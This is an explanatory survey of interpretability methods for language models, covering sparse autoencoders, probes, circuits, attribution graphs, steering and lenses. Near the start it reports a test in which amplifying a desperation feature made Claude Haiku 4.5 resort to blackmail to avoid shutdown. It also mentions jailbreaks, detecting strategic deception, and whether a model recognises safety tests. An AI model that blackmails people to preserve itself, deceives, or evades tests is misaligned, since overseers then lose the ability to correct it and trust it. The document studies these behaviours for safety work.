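The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking items, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right item always came first, and random ordering gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 from the activating passages alone, and 0.355 when it also saw the words that each item promotes and the later items it connects to. Ten groups are few, but in this test the activating passages, which are the standard evidence for a label, were barely better than chance at predicting an item's effect. Telling similar items apart can matter for safety. Several items in Claude Haiku 4.5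 looked related to desperation, but only one of them, when turned up, made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario to avoid being shut down.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying features linked to refusal made a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers but worsened its performance on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

### Production models and the unexplained remainder

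In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the researchers strongly amplified it, the model started describing itself as the bridge. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 in the same year. This work showed that SAEs could find recognisable features in production models, but it did not settle how much of the model those features captured.

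The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. It is 0 for an SAE that always returns the mean and 1 for a perfect one. Anthropic's SAEs reached at least 65%, and the figure was 89% in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 tests with 64 items active. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, call the unexplained part "dark matter". They blame training on broad text, which makes a dictionary of limited size use its items for common, generic patterns, so they train on medical text alone to free items for that subject.

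An SAE that explains much of the variance has not necessarily learned the right items. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. As features, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and they made each activation from about 20 of them. Some directions were common and others extremely rare, as in real text. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 items and the right sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of each other, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

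### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one item with several narrower ones. This is an improvement when an item for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks, but the item may instead become a set of detectors for particular words.

Feature absorption is more harmful. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are active at the word "short". An SAE with an item for each direction uses a code of 1 on each, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the item for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, a code of 1.41 on that item alone gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the halfway direction, and the "starts with S" item stays off at "short". Reconstruction remains just as accurate because "short"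 always starts with S. But anyone who uses the "starts with S" item as a detector will miss the word "short", and a label based on that item's strongest activations will not show this exception.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the items in the two dictionaries one to one, making the overall agreement as close as possible, and counted a match as shared if both the encoder directions and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of 32,768 items were shared. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 items were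 shared. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of items appeared in only one.

Some of the unshared items had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, yet its counterpart in the other dictionary was unrelated. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work of this kind used smaller dictionaries and the λ penalty, which they too found more stable than TopK.

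Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one SAE's dictionary reappeared in the others, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. The shares of stable and unstable features depend on the type of SAE and the number of features it may use.

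| Type of SAE | Items on per token | Explained variance | Stable items | Unstable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| λ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

Longer training helped up to a point, but about 8% of items were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The descriptions of unstable items were more often about fragments of words. Because these items are also on less often, the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, and this still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. That result is reassuring about GPT-2's average performance, but a rare but important concept, such as a particular kind of deception, would barely affect an average.

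Some of the disagreement between seeds may be only apparent. Suppose the loop of weekdays lies in a plane, and an SAE covers that plane with three items 120 degrees apart. Another run might find the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Either dictionary can rebuild every point of the plane, but no item in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any item in the other, so the test counts all of them as unshared. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data that had 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%.

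In GPT-2, the unstable items of different runs also lie in much the same subspace. But that subspace is large. By the paper's measure, its effective dimension is 59–65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable items. Two runs may therefore share the subspace and still have no concepts in common within it.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

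A method that detects what a network has learned should find less in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for random and trained networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and scores fell close to chance.

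The likely reason is that a random network's activations still carry information about which token it received. An item that activates on one particular token is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about that token. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while items from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference, but stability across seeds did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a random GPT-2, the share of stable items collapsed.

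Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose dictionary directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They were equally good at editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. But this restriction is loose, because a dictionary direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

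Freezing the directions entirely is a better test. Explained variance for the JumpReLU type then fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for another type fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so learning the directions helps. It did not help on one benchmark, where the task was to recognise a concept, such as a text's topic, from the single best dictionary item. Frozen and trained dictionaries both reached 0.70 there at one sparsity setting. Among 73,728 random directions, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

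### Comparisons with simple probes

If SAE features were the concepts a model uses, we would expect them to make those concepts easier to detect. The standard tool for detecting a concept is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations.

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that did not appear in training. They expected that a probe limited to a few SAE items would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so do better on new requests. The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was over 0.999 on the new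 requests. A probe on a single SAE item could not fit the training data, and one on about 20 items fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On familiar data, these scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activations, but the gap was 0.048 on the new requests, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore contained information that helped to recognise harmful intent. The result helped persuade DeepMind to give SAE research a lower priority.

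SAEs could at best have matched a linear probe that scores 0.999. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a broader test on 113 datasets. It simulates a practitioner who tries five ordinary kinds of classifier and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then tests whether adding SAE probes to the options improves the final result. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half the labels wrong. On eight datasets with altered test examples, they often did worse than a plain linear probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that early successes kept disappearing once they found a stronger baseline.

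SAEs did help DeepMind find a fault in its data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before training any probes, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also found such faults with SAEs, but they could find them without SAEs by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

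### Whether a dictionary has to be unique

These results indicate that the items in an SAE's dictionary are not the network's own units. The network is the same in every run, so any units of its own are also the same. If an SAE found those units, its dictionary would stay the same when the seed or the number of permitted items changed, but it does not.

The argument succeeds against unstable items but is weaker against the half of GPT-2's dictionary that reappears almost every time. Those items must depend partly on training, since few of them survive in a random network. They still might not be the network's units, because stability also depends on the SAE, and a consistent method can make the same mistake on every run. The most stable SAE type in the table reconstructs GPT-2's activations worst.

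Paulo and Belrose give the usual reply, that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. On this view, two dictionaries for the same model can share few items without either being wrong. Splitting only changes the level of detail, and two sets of items that cover the same plane are two choices of coordinates for it. Absorption is harder to excuse, since an item for words starting with S that leaves out "short" is an error in any decomposition.

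Accepting the reply also means giving up one of the original hopes for SAEs, that researchers could list all of a model's features and check, for instance, that it will never lie. If an item for deception passes a steering test, that is evidence that the model represents something like deception, even if another seed would not find the item. But failing to find such an item shows very little, because a third of a dictionary's items may be missing from eight others.

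The June 2026 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the middle layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, while a turn-averaged SAE averages the residual stream over a whole message and encodes the average. With 64 features active at a time, a 500-token message would give 32,000 feature activations to read with the ordinary SAE and 64 with the turn-averaged one. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

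Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both dictionaries. It used a message's items to pick that message out of ten, and succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary items and 74% with turn-averaged ones. When asked which items described a message more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. The better dictionary therefore depends on whether the goal is to identify a message or summarise it. Neither test measures whether Qwen uses the items.

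## Circuits and causal tests

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular task. The components may be neurons, attention heads or dictionary items. To test whether a circuit carries out the task, researchers change its components and measure the effect on the output, because a component can be active during a task without contributing to it.

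### Active, necessary and sufficient

A component is active on an input if its activation is not zero. It is necessary for a behaviour if removing it alone stops the behaviour. A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if removing everything else does not stop it.

In the network r, both neurons are active and necessary at an input of 0.8, since deleting either one changes the output. Another network might answer "yes" when the activations of two neurons add up to more than 0.5. If both activations are 1, neither neuron is necessary, because the other is sufficient. A researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, other heads took over part of the job.

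### Patching an induction circuit

Transformers often continue a text by repeating whatever followed the same word earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Even a transformer with two layers and no MLPs can learn to do this with two attention heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of "Sally" also encodes that "Aunt" came just before. In the second layer, an induction head at the final "Aunt" computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt". It attends to "Sally" and copies it to the final position.

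Ablation means removing an activation, for instance by setting it to zero. Activation patching means replacing it with the activation from another input. To test the account above, take two prompts that differ only in who is the aunt:

- Prompt A: "Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Later, Aunt"
- Prompt B: "Uncle Sally met Aunt Bob. Later, Aunt"

Suppose the induction head attends only to the two names and gives a match a score of 2 and anything else 0. Each run uses prompt A and changes only the previous-token head's output.

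| Previous-token head | Score for Sally | Score for Bob | Attention to Sally and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 2 | 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Patched from prompt B | 0 | 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 |

Ablation shows that the induction head depends on the previous-token head to choose between the names. Patching shows what information the previous-token head supplies. After patching, the input still contains "Aunt Sally", but the model outputs "Bob".

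The results depend on what replaces the original activation. Replacing it with zero could make later layers fail for reasons unrelated to the task if the network never produces that value. Some researchers use the component's average activation instead. An activation from another prompt is more realistic, but it tests only what differs between the two prompts. For example, patching from a third prompt that also mentions Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob, in the same positions, would change nothing.

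Testing every connection this way is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and each needs its own run. A common shortcut multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that activation changes. This estimates the effect of every connection with two forward runs and one backward run. The estimate can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. For example, a ReLU neuron with an input of −0.2 has a gradient of zero, so the shortcut predicts no effect, even if the patch would raise the input to 0.5 and turn the neuron on.

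### How to build an attribution graph

Researchers found the induction circuit by studying very small models. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a way to propose circuits in a large model without starting from a hypothesis. Their attribution graphs trace how features lead to one output token on one prompt.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" begins with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. For an 18-layer research model, the transcoder had 10 million features. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

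Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so researchers correct the replacement for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction as an error term. The corrected model then has exactly the same activations as the original on that prompt. But nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graph of the model's computation does not show where they come from.

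They also freeze each head's attention weights at their values from the original run. With these and the model's rescaling factors fixed, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and these contributions are the connections in the graph. Each feature's contribution is its activation times a fixed weight. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.3 from error terms. The total is 2.5, so the error terms account for 12% of it.

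The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, including their influence through indirect paths. On a prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph, was 0.87 with light pruning and 0.70 with the default. After pruning, researchers group similar features by hand.

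The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may reach the same activations in a different way. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but errors compounded over later layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

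### Three findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million features.

*Two-step recall.* The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and turned on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both a shortcut and the two-step route.

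*Planned rhymes.* Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Changing these features at other positions had no effect. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

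Michael Batkin is a name unknown to the model, and when asked which sport he plays, it answers that it lacks the information. Its "can't answer" features seem to be on by default in conversations, and features for familiar people turn them off. Amplifying the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for Batkin, apparently at random. But amplifying the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse the same question about Michael Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than normal activations to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

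"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. The interventions are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but they provide no evidence that the method will find the mechanism behind a new answer.

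One reason for failure is frozen attention. When Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph for the Aunt Sally prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it connected the earlier "Sally" to the output but omitted the match with "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction circuit. Error terms are another reason. When a request to write malware contained scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

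### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tried to recover this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. The team built a graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711, picked out the most influential features, and measured which endings each one promotes for every possible starting year.

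Many of the features concerned larger numbers, as expected. But the top feature for one of the likely answers promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature worked only when the starting year was 1711. A third, influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and a fourth promoted even endings after odd starting years.

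Goodfire calls this picture somewhat less clean than the original, and suggests that choosing features from one prompt may be the cause. The result is mixed, although the task should suit the method because MLPs do most of the computation. The transcoder found relevant parts with far less labour than the original study, but someone who did not already know the answer might have mistaken them for a list of special cases.

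According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs for open models of up to 4 billion parameters and reproduced many of the original findings. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through a model's own MLP neurons rather than a replacement model, which avoids the transcoder's reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on their measures of sparsity and interpretability. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Arora and colleagues' results, because they compared neurons with SAE features.

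### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes the tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search completely, with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

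They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. There are several ways to build XOR from gates, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A single neuron can also be read as more than one gate. For example, ReLU(a + b) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. If any value above 0 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if only values above 1 count, it computes AND. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

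As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts partly reflect a lenient test. Adding a harmless neuron to a sufficient circuit produces another sufficient circuit, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. The test also ran each circuit alone, without checking whether its parts are necessary in the full network. A stricter standard would require a causal reason for leaving out each component. Méloux and colleagues support stricter standards, but they found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also accept that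 toy networks may differ from language models, but they want anyone relying on that difference to demonstrate it.

Two circuits that predict the same effects of every intervention are equally useful for controlling a model. They may still disagree on inputs outside the test, so one may be better than the other for predicting what the model will do on those inputs.

### The smallest circuit

Even where a smallest circuit exists, finding it may be impractical. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are intractable for MLPs, and that some remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size, assuming P ≠ NP or a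 similar standard conjecture. Méloux and colleagues see such results as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits.

The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier cases. Less ambitious searches are also fast. A researcher can keep deleting heads until deleting any one of those left would do harm, which takes at most 10,440 tests for 144 heads. But the order of deletion affects the result. Suppose four heads contribute 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to an answer that needs a total above 0.5. A search that deletes the strongest head first will end with the other three, although the strongest alone was enough.

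### Matching any algorithm to any network

Another way to explain a network is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching activations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA and determines the answer. To test the algorithm, a researcher runs the network on one sentence, replaces the activations thought to hold this variable with those from a second sentence, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer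 is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with an alignment map, which must be reversible. In the earlier French recipe example, converting two neurons' activations into a French readout and a cooking readout is a linear alignment map.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

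- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption. If the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's step itself, and produce activations that lead to the required output. The match then reflects what the map can compute, regardless of what the network does.

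Experiments found such maps in practice. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The type of map also affected conclusions about where the algorithm's variables are located. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the variables were much harder to manipulate with linear maps in the third layer than in the first, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

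The reply is that the test is still meaningful if the map is restricted. The version of Pythia with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Success with a linear map is therefore informative, because the test can fail. Defenders can add that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This argument is weakened by the fact that Sutter and colleagues scored their trained maps on held-out examples.

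Restricting the map can make the test miss an algorithm that the network uses. For example, a test that allows only linear maps will miss the algorithm if the network stores the variable nonlinearly. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map should be allowed to be. Researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore report which maps they allowed and how well the same maps did on an untrained network.

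### Decomposing the weights

All the methods so far explain activations. Another group of researchers tries to split up the weights, since these do the computing. Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and this table of weights:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 1 |
| Second output | 1 | 3 |

The table is the sum of two simpler tables. One has a 2 in every cell, so it adds the inputs, doubles the sum and sends it to both outputs. The other has rows 1, −1 and −1, 1, so it sends the difference between the inputs to the first output and the negative of that difference to the second. For inputs of 1 and 1, the first table alone gives the outputs, 4 and 4, because the second gives 0 and 0. This input uses all four weights of the original table but only one of the two pieces. The aim of parameter decomposition is to find pieces like these, each of which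 reads one direction and writes one direction, and only a few of which are needed for any one input.

Early versions of parameter decomposition worked only on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe the main earlier method as impractical because it required too much computation. Their replacement handled only slightly larger models. A version from April 2026 is the first to decompose a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever used, with an average of 205 at each token position.

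During training, a second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each input. The model's output should stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly removed. Removing all of them together would be too weak a test, because a piece that adds 5 and another that subtracts 5 would cancel out and both look unnecessary. The method therefore also searches for the combination whose partial or complete removal changes the output most.

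The decomposition is far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raises the loss to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from 6.7% to 5.3%. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also breaks the decomposition, so some of the pieces marked as unneeded do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable.

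Still, the method applies to attention, which attribution graphs leave out, as well as to MLPs. Many of its attention pieces span several heads. Two of them, for example, work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used their findings to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The main obstacle is size, as a trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times larger than the one studied.

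### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have simpler circuits instead of trying to simplify their analysis of a finished one. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each component connects to few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such models with ordinary dense ones that have a similar loss. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that pruning found had about one-sixteenth as many connections in the sparse models.

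The circuits passed both kinds of test. They performed the tasks without the rest of the network, and removing them from the full network severely damaged performance. More accurate circuits were possible but needed more connections.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The tests covered a sparse model for computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and a dense Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

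A sparse model, which has few connections, can do less than a dense model of the same size. In 2025, researchers did not yet know how to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A readable circuit in a sparse model also does not directly explain the dense models that people use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes "bridges", which are linear maps that translate activations between an existing dense model and a sparse one trained alongside it. The sparse model and the bridges are trained so that text prediction still works when some layers come from one model and some from the other. If the translation is accurate, researchers could find a mechanism in the sparse model and test it by intervening in the dense one.

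## Reading a model's internal states without a full account

A circuit describes how a model produces an output, but many questions about a model are narrower. Before releasing a model, a company may only want to know whether the model treats a safety test as a test. Researchers can look for the answer in the model's activations without working out how those activations arose.

### Linear probes

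The linear probes that outperformed SAE features at detecting harmful requests are the simplest tool for this. A linear probe turns a list of activations h into a probability that the input has some property:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, w·h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. To train a probe, researchers record the activations for labelled texts, then adjust w and b until p is high for texts with the property and low for the rest. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the French recipe example, a probe for French might have w = (3, 4) and b = −2.5. The French recipe's activations, 1.4 and 0.2, give a weighted sum of 5 and a probability of 0.92. The English recipe's activations, 0.8 and −0.6, give a sum of 0 and a probability of 0.08.

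Barez and colleagues recount that research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for properties such as syntactic category and sentence length in a layer's activations. They found many, but a probe can detect a property that the network never uses. Suppose the network r had a third hidden neuron, ReLU(−x), with an output weight of zero. A probe on that neuron could pick out every input below −0.3 without error. But r returns 0 for all negative inputs, and deleting the neuron would not change the network's output.

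Researchers use two standard checks on probes. In a control task, they train the same kind of probe on labels randomly assigned to words. If it does almost as well on these, its accuracy on the real property may only reflect its capacity to memorise. In amnesic probing, they remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect, like the question marks in DeepMind's harmless requests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. The benchmark would not reveal the fault if its examples came from the same source as the training data.

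### Steering vectors

Researchers use a steering vector to change what an activation represents instead of reading it. In the simplest recipe, they run the model on two prompts that differ in some property and subtract one activation vector from the other:

v = h(with the property) − h(without it)

They then run the model on new text and add a multiple of v at the same layer, so h becomes h + αv. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α suppresses it. In the two-neuron example, French text gives (0.6, 0.8) and English text gives (0, 0) when neither is about cooking, so v is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting v from the French recipe's (1.4, 0.2) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is what an English recipe gives.

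But v contains every difference between the two prompts. If the researchers had compared a French recipe with an English news report, v would have been (1.4, 0.2), the sum of the French and cooking directions. Subtracting that from the vector for a French news report leaves (−0.8, 0.6), whose French readout is 0, as intended, but whose cooking readout is −1. Anyone who checked only whether the output was still in French would count this as a success. Averaging over many pairs of prompts removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but keeps any that all the pairs share.

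Steering provides causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply. If it does comply, this shows that the direction matters for refusal. The direction may also do other things, and a large α can push activations to values that the network does not normally produce.

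### The Jacobian lens

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, so researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance, as they do with probes and steering vectors. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final conversion into token scores, skipping the layers in between. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists discoveries made with such tools, including that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language.

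The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and its readouts from earlier layers are often meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the later layers with a linear estimate of their average effect. The estimate is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the middle vector changes slightly. For layer ℓ, they compute

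J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over positions t in the text, over the positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts. The readout for an activation h is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W turns the final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

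When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it simply counted to five. As the count progressed, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the output. The researchers also found that suppressing the activations the lens can read left the model fluent but worse at complex internal reasoning, so these activations do more than prepare words.

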